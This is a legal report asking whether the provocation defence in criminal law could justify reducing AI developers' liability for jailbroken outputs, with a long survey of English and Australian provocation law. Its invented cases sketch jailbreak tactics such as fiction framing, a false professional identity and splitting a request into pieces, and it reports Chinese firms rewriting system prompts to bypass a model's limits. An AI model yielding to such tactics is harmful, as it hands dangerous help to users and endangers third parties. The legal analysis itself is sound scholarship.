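# Provocation in criminal law and the liability of AI developers for outputs that users elicit

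## The question and the argument by analogy

Provocation is a partial defence in criminal law. In its usual form, it reduces murder to manslaughter, rather than leading to an acquittal, when the victim's conduct made the killer lose self-control. The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Killing on provocation information sheet* (2023) gives the traditional explanation that the defence is "a concession to human frailty", because a person who kills in the heat of passion has not acted deliberately and in cold blood. Most Australian states have abolished or narrowed the defence, largely because it makes trials focus on whether the victim was to blame.

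Companies that build AI chatbots face a situation that looks somewhat similar. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users work hard to get the dangerous answers anyway. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* describes how testers write hostile queries so that developers can build protections against them, and how researchers have still found ways past those protections. It also describes the resulting problem of deciding who is liable when someone bypasses a model's protections and the model is used for harm. The comparison with provocation is one way to argue that the developer should be less liable if the user worked to get the harmful output.

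### Who can be liable, and for what

The developer is the company that trains an AI model and builds its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful outputs. The deployer is the company that offers the model to users in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but the developer and deployer can be different parties. AlienChat, a Chinese companion chatbot, ran on foreign models that its two creators had not built, as a defence lawyer stressed in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The press calls the creators developers, but they were deployers as this report uses the term.

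The user is whoever types the request. Adversarial prompting, or jailbreaking, means wording requests to get an output that the system's safeguards should prevent. An output counts as provoked when the user's efforts did more to cause it than the system's ordinary operation did.

An AI system cannot be a defendant, at least in English law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, that an AI has no legal personality. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. A claim against the developer must have another basis, such as the developer's own carelessness or a defect in its product.

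Three kinds of liability are at stake. Criminal liability means conviction and punishment by the state. Prosecutors usually have to prove a state of mind as well as an act, which is difficult with generative AI, according to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy forum. The systems are unpredictable, so it is hard to show that a developer knowingly caused a particular harm, and they have so many lawful uses that it is hard to show that the developer meant to further a crime. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to make prosecution easier. He plans to seek criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

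Civil liability means paying damages to the person harmed. The claimant may sue for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or under product liability (for a defect in the thing supplied). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the better main tool for general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

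Regulatory liability arises when a company breaches a duty owed to public authorities, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and it typically leads to fines or orders. For example, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese standards from November 2025 require providers to ensure that their models refuse questions clearly intended to elicit illegal content. This duty applies specifically when a user tries to elicit such content.

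One company can face several of these at once. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after expanding an earlier investigation to cover possible criminal charges.

### No liability and reduced liability

A developer who blames the user may want to escape liability altogether, or it may accept that it did wrong and ask for reduced liability. Provocation supports only the second, because a defendant who successfully pleads it is still convicted of manslaughter.

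Civil courts already reduce liability in this way when the injured person was partly at fault. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the UKJT's non-binding legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms. It says that contributory negligence, the English form of comparative fault, "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The reduction depends on how much the injured person was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm.

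Suppose a court values an injury at £100,000 and assigns 40% of the responsibility to the injured user. The developer pays £60,000. If the developer had no liability, the user would bear the whole loss.

Now suppose that the injured person is a blameless stranger and the 40% share is the user's. If each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the stranger collects £60,000 from the developer and must pursue the user for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the stranger can collect the full £100,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover £40,000 from the user. The developer may end up paying the same amount under both rules, but if the user has no money, the stranger loses the £40,000 under the first rule and the developer loses it under the second.

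Several existing rules and proposals lead to no liability at all:

- **Misuse by a bad actor.** In the UKJT's view, as Pinsent Masons reports it, a developer is unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to do so when it should have. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.
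- **Superseding cause.** This is a later act by someone else that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026), discussing infringement by AI systems, accepts that a sophisticated user's malicious prompt can have this effect. It adds that the developer may still share liability if it negligently built a tool that was so easy to exploit.
- **A statutory safe harbour.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes full protection from tort claims over user misuse, as an incentive for companies to join a private oversight scheme. A weaker version would only presume that the developer took reasonable care, and the claimant could rebut the presumption with evidence.

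Where one of these applies, a partial defence is unnecessary. The same is true in criminal law, where Queensland's provocation section, for instance, applies only once the prosecution has established the elements of murder. The argument from provocation therefore matters only for developers who would otherwise be liable, and any developer that relies on it gives up the claim to have done nothing wrong. That may be one reason companies prefer to argue misuse, as OpenAI has done in litigation over a user's death.

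### Three cases

The following cases are invented, and they differ in who did the prompting and who got hurt.

**Case A.** A user in distress wants information about self-harm. The chatbot would refuse a direct request, so she says she is writing a short story and asks on behalf of a character. The chatbot answers, she acts on the answer, and she is injured.

**Case B.** A user spends an evening on adversarial prompting. He invents a professional identity, splits his request into harmless-looking pieces and rewords it after each refusal, until the model gives him instructions for making an incendiary device. He builds the device and uses it to injure a stranger.

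**Case C.** A user asks, in plain words, which two cleaning products are safe to use together. The answer is wrong, and the fumes injure his flatmate.

Nobody provoked the output in case C, so C is the baseline. If the developer should be less liable in A or B, the reason must be something that C lacks.

Real disputes are less tidy, as two recent Chinese prosecutions show. In the AlienChat case, 3,618 of the 12,495 chats in a court sample from 150 paying users contained obscene material. A defence lawyer told the South China Morning Post that "the users directed the conversation this way". On December 3, 2026, a Shanghai appeal court nonetheless left the defendants' prison terms at four years and 18 months, and changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and disseminating it (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News).

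*“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), from China's Legal Daily (法治日报), reports the second case, from the city of Yuyao. Six defendants had built an image-generating chatbot, and they pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had set up, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It imposed terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

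Neither is an instance of case B. In both, the courts found that the defendants had rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) to get past the underlying model's limits, so the adversarial prompting came from the company's side. If anyone could complain of provocation, it would be the developer of the underlying model, which nobody had charged.

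### The argument

No published work appears to draw this exact analogy between provocation and a developer's liability, so the argument below is a reconstruction. The closest is *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025), which asks whether AI agents that learn by trial and error and react without planning can act with intent. It remarks that provocation, which "modifies not absolves the actor of wrongdoing", seems to fit this fast, reactive behaviour. But the paper is about the agent's intent, not its developer's liability. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's question of whether a malfunctioning program could claim something like the insanity defence.

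Other writers use different comparisons. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, examines the rules on wild animals, on agents and their principals, and on parents and children, finds them all inadequate, and proposes to protect users who are merely careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) comes closer to the conclusion at issue, though for different reasons, when it holds that jailbreaking would have a significant impact on the developer's liability. Once the user has jailbroken the model, the remaining question is whether the developer was negligent, and the common law is reluctant to criminalize a failure to act. Courts have sometimes punished a person who could have controlled the wrongdoer and did not, such as a passenger who could have prevented a car crash, but a developer is not present with the user as a passenger is with a driver.

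Set out in steps, the argument from provocation runs as follows:

1. The law sometimes blames a wrongdoer less because another person's conduct prompted the wrong.
2. That reduction is justified.
3. An adversarial user stands to the developer as the provoker stands to the killer.
4. Whatever justifies the reduction for the killer is also present in the developer.
5. Reducing the developer's liability would not wrong victims or weaken safety.

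Therefore, the developer's liability for provoked outputs should be reduced.

Premise 1 is a claim about existing law, and it does not rest only on the law of murder. Mondaq's *Provocation Defence in Australia* explains that a New South Wales sentencing statute lets courts reduce a sentence because of provocation, in some circumstances even for domestic violence offences. Contributory negligence is a weaker analogy than it first appears. Mishcon de Reya gives the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and avoidable. The driver failed to protect himself, but he did nothing to make the AI suggest that route.

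Premise 2 is a moral claim, and a reader who thinks that legislatures were right to abolish provocation may reject it. Those who accept it still have to explain why the reduction is justified. Some lawyers treat provocation as an excuse, on the grounds that the killing was wrong but a person who has lost self-control is less to blame for it. Others treat it as a partial justification, because the victim's own behaviour made the response less wrong.

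Whether provocation is an excuse or a partial justification matters a good deal for premise 4. If it is an excuse, the developer needs an equivalent of a loss of self-control. A defender of the argument could point to the safeguards, which work in ordinary use but give way under pressure. The defender could also adapt the ordinary-person test (would a person with ordinary self-control have reacted like this?) by asking whether a reasonably well-protected system would have given way too. An opponent will reply that the model gave way, while the company made its training and release decisions calmly, months earlier. If provocation is a partial justification, the developer needs a victim whose conduct counts against them. Case A might provide one, depending on how much blame a distressed person deserves for a disguised request, but case B does not, because the stranger did nothing.

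That stranger also complicates premise 3. In the standard provocation case, the provoker is the person who dies, so the case involves two people. Case A follows this pattern because the user both elicits the output and is harmed by it. In case B, the output harms a third person instead of the provoker.

Premise 5 is partly factual, and there is some evidence on it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used an experiment with mock jurors to study how people shift blame from an AI system to its user. Users usually have less money than deployers, so this shift can leave victims with less than the law entitles them to. As a remedy, the study recommends joint and several liability between negligent deployers and users. It concludes that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by innocent deployers just to ensure the victim gets paid.

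Liability gives a developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards, and reducing liability for provoked outputs would weaken that reason in the situations those safeguards are meant for. But Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort claims to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which is worrying because society relies so heavily on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts checking the developers' work, rather than reduced liability afterwards.

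## How provocation reduces murder to manslaughter

In English law, murder is an unlawful killing by someone who intended to kill or to cause really serious injury, and a person in a rage can have that intention. A defendant who pleads provocation argues that the circumstances made the killing less blameworthy, without denying the intention. If the plea succeeds, the judge can choose the sentence.

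English judges developed the defence case by case, and courts in Australia and elsewhere inherited it. The Law Commission, the independent body that proposes law reforms for England and Wales, says in its consultation paper *Partial Defences to Murder* (2003) that the defence's theoretical foundations go back to the seventeenth century and that the defence has never been truly coherent. That history supports premise 1 of the argument from provocation but provides no settled justification for premise 2.

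### From Mawgridge to the Homicide Act

Murder traditionally required malice aforethought, in the sense of premeditation. Someone who killed in sudden anger had not premeditated the killing, so the crime was manslaughter. But if the response bore no reasonable relation to the provocation, judges treated malice as implied, so the killing was still murder.

In *R v Mawgridge* (1707), Lord Holt, the Chief Justice, set out which kinds of provocation counted. Mawgridge had insulted a woman, and when another man asked him to leave the room, he threw a bottle at the man. The man threw one back, and Mawgridge killed him with a sword. This was murder, because the returned bottle did not count as provocation. Lord Holt listed four situations in which a killing would be only manslaughter:

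- The victim had assaulted the killer in a quarrel, even if only by pulling his nose or flicking his forehead.
- The killer was taking a friend's side in a fight.
- The killer was rescuing someone whom others were wrongfully holding by force.
- The killer had caught the victim in adultery with the killer's wife.

A pulled nose now seems a very poor reason to kill someone. The legal historian Jeremy Horder uses the code of honour of the time to explain why the law once accepted it as provocation, and the Law Commission adopts his account. People thought it virtuous for a man of honour to answer certain insults with controlled violence. If he went somewhat too far and killed the other man, they blamed natural human frailty and did not think he should hang.

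During the nineteenth century, judges moved from a list of situations to a general standard. In *R v Welsh* (1869), the judge asked whether the provocation might naturally cause "an ordinary and reasonably minded man" to lose his self-control and act as the defendant had. In applying this test, later judges made no allowance for a hot temper or a mental deficiency, and held that words alone could be enough only in extreme circumstances.

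The classic definition of provocation comes from *R v Duffy* (1949). Renee Duffy had killed her violent husband with a hatchet and a hammer while he was in bed. Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that provocation meant conduct by the dead man that would cause any reasonable person, and did cause the accused, to suffer a sudden and temporary loss of self-control. The accused had to be so subject to passion that he was for the moment "not master of his mind". The jury convicted Duffy of murder.

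Parliament then changed the defence through section 3 of the Homicide Act 1957. Things said, as well as things done, could now amount to provocation. If there was evidence that something had provoked the defendant to lose self-control, the judge had to let the jury decide whether the provocation was enough to make a reasonable man do as the defendant did.

### The elements

**Provoking conduct.** Lord Holt's list had required a serious wrong by the victim, by the standards of 1707. After 1957, this requirement almost disappeared. The standard jury direction defined "provoked" as only "caused", so even lawful and blameless behaviour could qualify. The courts accepted that a crying baby or a planning officer enforcing an order could provoke a killing. The Law Commission observed that this reasoning left no principled ground for excluding a barking dog or a late bus, although the statute did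 exclude them.

The defendant must actually have lost self-control. A calm killer who uses an insult as an opportunity has no provocation defence, however bad the insult. But the loss need not be total. In *Phillips v The Queen* (1969), defence counsel argued that a man who has lost his self-control is no longer a reasonable man, and so cannot be fully responsible for anything he does. Lord Diplock rejected the assumption that there is nothing between "icy detachment and going berserk". He said people respond to provocation in degrees, with angry words, a blow or, if the provocation is gross, a weapon.

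The Law Commission's *Partial Defences to Murder* (2004), the final report after the consultation, criticizes the whole concept of loss of self-control. The phrase can mean being unable to exercise self-control or merely failing to exercise it, and no psychiatrist can tell a court which happened. Psychiatrists also told the Commission that people who lose self-control and kill generally do so when the risk to themselves is low. An angry strong man may "lose control" with someone smaller, but an abused woman who attacked a stronger man would probably come off worse. She is more likely to wait until he is off his guard, which looks like planning.

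The ordinary-person test is difficult because courts must decide how much the imaginary ordinary person should resemble the defendant. In *Bedder v DPP* (1954), an impotent youth killed a prostitute who had jeered at his impotence. The House of Lords held that the jury should imagine a man who was not impotent, to whom the insult would have meant almost nothing.

In *DPP v Camplin* (1978), a boy of 15 had killed a man who, on the boy's account, had raped him and then laughed at him. The trial judge told the jury to consider how a reasonable adult would have reacted. The House of Lords held that the jury should instead consider someone with the self-control expected of an ordinary person of the defendant's age and sex, who shared any of his other characteristics that affected how serious the provocation was to him.

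*Camplin* therefore separates how grave the provocation was for this defendant from how much self-control the law should expect of him. In *R v Smith (Morgan)* (2000), the House of Lords blurred this distinction again. Smith, who had a depressive illness, killed a man who denied stealing his tools. By three votes to two, the judges allowed the jury to consider whether the depression had reduced the self-control that society could expect of him. The Law Commission thought this test contradicted itself, since it required the jury to decide how an ordinary person would behave if he had an abnormal condition that reduced his self-control. The Commission also found the minority's approach artificial, because the same trait can make an insult hurt more and the anger harder to contain.

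The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jersey, settled the matter in *Attorney-General for Jersey v Holley* (2005). Holley, an alcoholic, had killed his girlfriend with an axe. The court held by six to three that his alcoholism could not lower the standard of self-control. If she had taunted him about his drinking, the jury could have considered the alcoholism in judging how badly the taunt hurt, but it would still have had to ask what someone with ordinary self-control might have done. English courts followed *Holley* instead of the House of Lords' earlier decision.

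The High Court of Australia had reached much the same position in *Stingel v The Queen* (1990). The defendant had been stalking a former girlfriend despite a court order. By his account, he found her having sex with another man in a car, the man swore at him, and he fetched a knife and killed the man. The court held that a jury should judge the gravity of the provocation from the defendant's position, with his history and personal attributes, and then ask whether provocation of that gravity could have made an ordinary person lose self-control and act as he did. Only youth could lower the standard of self-control. Stingel could not meet the test even on his own account, so the court upheld the trial judge's decision to withdraw the defence from the jury.

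*Masciantonio v The Queen* (1995) concerned a man who had stabbed his son-in-law, who had mistreated the man's daughter. The High Court kept the *Stingel* test and explained that the jury should compare the kind and degree of the reaction, rather than how long it lasted or its exact physical form. Justice McHugh dissented, arguing that a single standard of self-control treats people unequally unless the ordinary person shares the defendant's ethnic or cultural background.

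In both countries, the test is what an ordinary person could or might have done, not what that person would have done. The Law Commission defended this choice by arguing that an ordinary person would probably not kill even under extreme provocation. The defence would therefore rarely succeed if the test used "would".

The longer the gap between the provocation and the killing, the more the killing looks like revenge. Early judges were flexible about the length of the gap. In one old case, a father saw his son bleeding after a fight, ran three-quarters of a mile and struck the other boy, who died, with a small cudgel. The verdict was manslaughter, because the father's passion had lasted the whole way and nobody would have expected such a weapon to kill. By 1913, the English courts considered two hours too long.

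The requirement in *Duffy* that a loss of self-control be "sudden" disadvantaged defendants, often abused women, whose anger and fear had built up over years. Judges stretched the defence to cover these "slow-burn" cases, with side effects that the Law Commission disliked. In one case, a father armed himself with a sawn-off shotgun and a razor, drove to the home of a man who had been supplying drugs to his sons, and shot him. The Court of Appeal quashed his murder conviction because the jury should have been allowed to consider provocation, but the Commission thought the killing was clearly considered revenge.

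**Proof.** Once there is some evidence of provocation, the prosecution must prove to the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defence does not apply. Under the 1957 Act, the judge had to raise the issue whenever there was such evidence, even if the defendant's lawyers preferred not to. A defendant who pleads diminished responsibility, the partial defence for people with an abnormality of mind, must instead show that it probably applies.

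### Why the mandatory sentence mattered

For most crimes, the judge can take provocation into account by passing a lighter sentence, but the sentence for murder is fixed. It was death for every murder until 1957 and for some murders until 1965, and it has been life imprisonment since. A killer who deserved some leniency could therefore get a lighter sentence from the court only by avoiding a murder conviction.

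Manslaughter by provocation carried a much shorter sentence than murder. In 2004, the Law Commission put the ordinary sentence for manslaughter provoked by jealousy or unfaithfulness at five to seven years, and at less than three years where the provocation was extreme. Prisoners could be released after serving half. Under Queensland's mandatory sentence, by comparison, a murderer must usually serve at least 20 years before release on parole, according to the Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Equality and integrity* (2025).

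This gap affected how people pleaded as well as how judges sentenced them. The Law Commission recounts, from a newspaper report, the case of a man named Osborn, who stabbed an intruder who had assaulted one of Osborn's friends and forced his way into the house. Osborn's barrister thought a jury would very likely accept self-defence and acquit him, but there was a small chance of a murder conviction and a life sentence. Osborn therefore pleaded guilty to manslaughter by provocation and received five years.

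The Commission came to believe that the mandatory sentence had distorted the defence. Courts and juries had widened provocation to spare defendants they felt some sympathy for, and would probably stretch any reformed version in the same way. Almost all of the Commission's consultees agreed that provocation should stay as long as the mandatory sentence did.

Many also wanted to keep the defence even if the mandatory life sentence were abolished, which surprised the Commission. They argued that the label of murder carries a unique stigma, and that the public may find a short sentence easier to accept if a jury has first decided that the crime was not murder. The Commission was persuaded, and recommended reforming the defence instead of abolishing it. A developer facing a claim for damages has no equivalent of the life sentence to avoid, so an argument for reducing its liability would have to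 rest on blame or labelling.

### Frailty or a share in the wrong

The excuse rationale focuses on the defendant's state of mind. A judge said in 1837 that "though the law condescends to human frailty, it will not indulge human ferocity". The American scholar Joshua Dressler defended a modern version in 1988. He argued that serious provocation can make an ordinary person so angry that obeying the law becomes much harder, and that it is unfair to blame that person as much as someone who kills calmly. On his view, the victim's conduct does not reduce the worth of the victim's life.

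Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer, argued in 1976 that provocation is a partial justification. On his view, a person who has suffered a serious and deliberate wrong is to some extent morally entitled to retaliate against the wrongdoer. Killing is still never right, but the provoked killer went too far in doing something partly legitimate, whereas the unprovoked killer had no legitimate ground for any violence. Ashworth thought that unlawfulness was what Lord Holt's four situations had in common. Horder disagreed, because that does not explain why people at the time felt some wrongs to be so much graver than others.

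Each view fits part of the law poorly. If only the strength of the emotion matters, it is hard to see why its cause should matter. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, comes close to this position. It reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer acted under "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse. Victoria Nourse's study of American cases, which the Law Commission discusses at length, found that judges had let juries consider this defence for men whose partners had simply left them. In another case, the defendant had killed someone for taking his parking place, and the jury asked the judge in a note, "Whose norms apply, his or ours?" Sanford Kadish, an American scholar, pointed out that the defence had failed in the cases Nourse described, but the Commission still did not want a test that let such claims reach a jury.

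Treating provocation as a partial justification explains why the reason for the defendant's anger matters, but not how a baby's crying could ever have counted as provocation. It is also open to the complaint that the defendant is blaming the victim.

Nourse proposed a "warranted excuse", in which the defendant's emotion is justified even though the act that follows is not. A woman who kills her rapist has good reason for her outrage, and the law already condemns what he did. A man who kills his wife for leaving him may be just as upset, but she has done nothing that the law would punish. The Law Commission adopted this reasoning in 2004. In its view, the defendant needed a legitimate reason to feel seriously wronged, and that reason partly excused the violence without justifying it.

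The public evidence is mixed. The Commission's consultees split fairly evenly between treating provocation as an excuse, treating it as a justification and having no defence at all, although some disliked the labels. In a small survey for the Commission, Barry Mitchell asked 62 people about a husband who killed his unfaithful wife after she taunted him. Just over half thought the taunt made the crime less serious, explaining that he had reacted spontaneously. That explanation fits the excuse rationale better than the idea that the wife was partly in the wrong.

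### When the provoker is not the person killed

In some provocation cases, the person killed had wronged someone other than the killer, as when a father kills the man who raped his child. Lord Holt's list already included killings on behalf of a friend or a stranger. Both rationales fit such cases fairly well, because the father's anger is understandable and the man he killed did the wrong that caused it.

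Cases where the defendant kills someone other than the provoker are harder. Devlin's definition in *Duffy* excluded them because it required the provoking conduct to be the dead man's. The 1957 Act contained no such restriction, and in *R v Davies* (1975) the Court of Appeal accepted that provocation could come from someone other than the victim.

Under partial justification, that result makes no sense. If the killer is less guilty because the victim did wrong, the killer has nothing to rely on when the victim is innocent. *R v Scriva (No 2)*, an Australian case from 1951, fits this view. A father saw a driver hit his daughter, went after the driver with a knife, and killed a bystander who tried to hold him back. The court refused to let him plead provocation because the bystander had not provoked him.

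An excuse does not depend on the victim in this way. The father was just as enraged whoever he attacked, and if rage made self-control harder, it did so in both attacks. Excuse is the only rationale that could help the developer in case B.

But the excuse rationale may not help much even there, because of the ordinary-person test. In 2004, the Law Commission thought this test made it unnecessary to require that the provocation come from the person killed, since "no person of ordinary tolerance and self-restraint" would deliberately respond to one person's provocation with violence against another. The exceptions it had in mind were accidents and mistakes, such as a blow aimed at the provoker that lands on someone else. An excuse can cover a misdirected blow much more easily than a decision to attack a different person.

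### Provocation the defendant invited

Mawgridge had thrown the first bottle, so the bottle thrown back at him was a response to his own violence. The Law Commission distinguishes a narrow and a broad form of this self-induced provocation. In the narrow form, a man who already means to kill goads his victim into reacting to give himself an excuse. The Commission saw no argument for letting him use the defence, because the victim's reaction was not the real cause of the attack.

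In the broad form, the defendant merely does something that is likely to provoke others. He may be a blackmailer, or someone standing up for a victim of racism in front of a hostile crowd. The Commission could not devise a rule that separated the bad cases from the good ones, so it left them to the jury's common sense.

The courts had struggled with the same problem. In *Edwards v The Queen* (1973), the Privy Council held that a blackmailer could not ordinarily rely on his victim's predictable hostile reaction as provocation, although an extreme reaction might be different. In *R v Johnson* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that section 3 of the 1957 Act required the judge to leave even self-induced provocation to the jury. The rationales for the defence suggest why self-induced provocation is difficult. If the defence is an excuse, it depends on loss of control, and someone who starts a fight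 may lose control just as completely as someone who does not, but is more to blame for being in that position. If it is a partial justification, it depends on whether the other person's reaction was itself a wrong, and a fair response to what the defendant did first gives the defendant no grievance.

### Loss of control since 2009

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 abolished provocation in England and Wales and replaced it with a partial defence called "loss of control". The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) lists three requirements under section 54. The killing must result from the defendant's loss of self-control, the loss of self-control must have a "qualifying trigger", and a person of the defendant's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint and in the defendant's circumstances, might have reacted in the same or a similar way. The jury ignores circumstances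 that matter only because they reduce the defendant's general capacity for self-restraint, so Parliament in effect chose *Holley* over *Smith (Morgan)*.

Under section 55, one trigger is the defendant's fear of serious violence from the victim, against the defendant or another identified person. The other is something done or said that amounted to extremely grave circumstances and gave the defendant "a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged". A combination of the two also qualifies. The fear trigger was new. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had supported bringing anger and fear together, arguing that they are almost identical physiologically and often occur together in people who kill.

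Parliament also narrowed the defence. It is not available to a defendant who acted in "a considered desire for revenge", or who incited the violence or the wrong in order to have an excuse to use violence. The second exclusion is narrow, and in *R v Dawes* (2013) the Court of Appeal confirmed that a defendant does not lose the defence merely by looking for trouble. Sexual infidelity cannot count as a trigger, although in *R v Clinton* (2012) the same court allowed juries to consider it as part of the context when there is another trigger.

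The Act does not fully settle the position of third parties. Section 55 requires the feared violence to come from the person killed, but does not specify who must have done or said the grave thing. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) describes it as something the victim did or said, which is the usual case. A defendant who killed someone other than the wrongdoer would still have to satisfy the ordinary-person test.

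The burden of proof is unchanged, but the judge has regained some power to withhold the defence, which goes to the jury only if a properly directed jury could reasonably conclude that it might apply. The loss of control no longer has to be sudden. The Law Commission had wanted to drop the loss-of-control requirement altogether, because it caused confusion where there was a delay before the killing and favoured typically male reactions. According to the Law Commission, the Government refused because it thought the danger of opening the defence to "cold-blooded killing" was too great. An abused woman who kills while her abuser sleeps may therefore still have trouble showing that she lost control.

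The Law Commission is now reviewing the whole law of homicide. In June 2026, it provisionally proposed splitting murder into two degrees. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and carry a mandatory life sentence. Second-degree murder would cover killings by someone who intended only serious injury and carry a maximum sentence of life. A successful partial defence to first-degree murder would lead to a verdict of "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, and the maximum sentence would also be life. The Law Commission reasons that these defendants meant to kill, so it is misleading to convict them of the same offence as people who killed through gross negligence.

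No partial defence would be available for second-degree murder. Under the Law Commission's consultation questions, circumstances akin to loss of control would instead be considered "in mitigation at sentencing". The Commission's reason is that partial defences exist mainly to avoid the mandatory sentence, which would not apply to these defendants. The criminal law theorist Victor Tadros had objected to a similar scheme in 2006. He asked why provocation should make a person who meant to kill less culpable, but not a person who meant only to injure. Mitigation would address his objection with respect to sentence length, but the verdict would not record that the defendant who intended less harm was provoked.

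These proposals concern where the partial defences fit among the homicide offences, not what a defendant must show to use them. The consultation closed on September 30, 2026. According to its *Law of homicide* project page, the Law Commission expects to publish a consultation paper in summer 2027 on the defences themselves and on sentencing for murder, and a final report in 2028.

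## The objection that provocation puts the victim on trial

Whether provocation is an excuse or a partial justification, the jury has to examine what the dead person did before the killing. Critics object to this inquiry and to its effects. Their objection combines four claims, and a reader could accept some of them without the others:

- The trial turns to the victim's behaviour. Danielle Tyson, an Australian criminologist, argues in *Sex, Culpability and the Defence of Provocation* that the law builds a story about how a woman's body incites male violence, in which she was "asking for it".
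- The victim cannot answer. Jenny Morgan, a law professor in Melbourne, makes this argument in *Provocation Law and Facts* (1997), subtitled "Dead Women Tell No Tales, Tales Are Told About Them".
- The defence suits anger better than fear. Adrian Howe, another Australian scholar, and Victoria Nourse both object to its use by men whose partners had left them. Other critics object to its use by men who kill after another man's sexual advance.
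- The public learns that some victims share the blame. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, in *Defences to Homicide* (2004), thought the defence could suggest that some victims' lives are worth less than others.

### The killer's account

Morgan's main example is *Moffa v The Queen* (1977). Moffa killed his wife with a piece of pipe. He said she had told him that she no longer loved him and had been sleeping with everyone in the street. He also said she had thrown nude photographs of herself at him, and then a telephone. There were no other witnesses.

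The judges of the High Court of Australia worked from this account but described it differently. Chief Justice Barwick wrote of a "vituperative and scornful rejection" and thought the wife's words might imply that Moffa was sexually inadequate. Justice Gibbs, who dissented, wrote that she had said she did not love her husband and intended to leave, had admitted adultery and had used some vulgar abuse. He added that Moffa had taken most of the photographs himself. The majority held that the jury should have been allowed to consider provocation, and the court replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

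Morgan argues that the Chief Justice's adjectives made his conclusion more likely, because without them the wife "did not do or say very much". She does not claim to know what happened in that bedroom. On appeal, judges deciding whether a jury should consider provocation must take the view of the facts most favourable to the accused, so the law reports record the killer's version. A casebook widely used in Victorian law schools then left out Gibbs's dissent.

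In *Stingel*, by contrast, the former girlfriend survived. She gave evidence and denied having sex in the car, but the High Court had to assume that Stingel's account was true.

*R v Ramage* (2004) is the best-known example from Victoria. James Ramage killed his wife, Julie, a month after she left him. The NZ Herald reported that he lured her to the marital home after making sure nobody else would be there, beat her unconscious, strangled her and buried her in a shallow grave. He claimed that she had called sex with him repulsive and had boasted about her new lover.

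According to the journalist Karen Kissane, the prosecution answered that Julie would never have taunted him, because he had been violent before and she was afraid of him. But Kissane reported in a second article that the jurors did not hear that he had once head-butted her and broken her nose, or how many times she had told people she feared he would kill her. They did hear that he was controlling, but in little detail. A feminist rewriting of the sentencing judgment, also titled *R v Ramage*, gives more detail. For example, the family's cleaner said that Julie hid money in the house to pay her extra and made her promise not to tell him.

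After two days, the jury found Ramage guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years. Because the prosecution had to disprove provocation, the jurors needed only to think that his account might be true, so the verdict did not establish that Julie had said any of the things he claimed. Yet the NZ Herald repeated her alleged words as fact. Kissane reports in *I knew my sister had been killed, twin says* that Julie's twin sister was angry that the defence had dwelt on Julie's affairs while the court allowed no mention of the broken nose.

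Better rules of evidence could fix part of this problem. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended letting juries hear more of what a dead person had told others, if she said it soon after the events or in circumstances that made it very likely to be reliable. Victoria had also stopped allowing defendants to make unsworn statements, and one participant in the Commission's consultations thought this reduced the danger of invented provocation. But Tyson observes that a dead person's account can reach a trial only through other people's words, and neither change could supply Julie Ramage's account of her last few minutes.

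Chamanjot Singh's trial in New South Wales in 2012 raised the same difficulty. Singh, who had cut the throat of his wife, Manpreet Kaur, said he lost self-control because she told him she loved someone else and threatened to have his permission to live in Australia withdrawn. The jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he could seek parole after six years. The case led to a parliamentary inquiry and a narrower defence, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Abolishing the Partial Defence of Provocation* recounts.

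A defendant can even use one victim's alleged words to support a provocation defence for killing another. In *R v Gardner* (1989), a man broke into his former partner's house and killed both her and a man sleeping in a separate bedroom, whom she had invited there for protection. Gardner claimed that she had taunted him about having sex with the guest. The jury convicted him of manslaughter for her death but of murder for the guest's, because the judge had confined the defence to her killing. The appeal court held that provocation was available for both. Morgan notes that Gardner had been threatening to kill the woman for up to a year.

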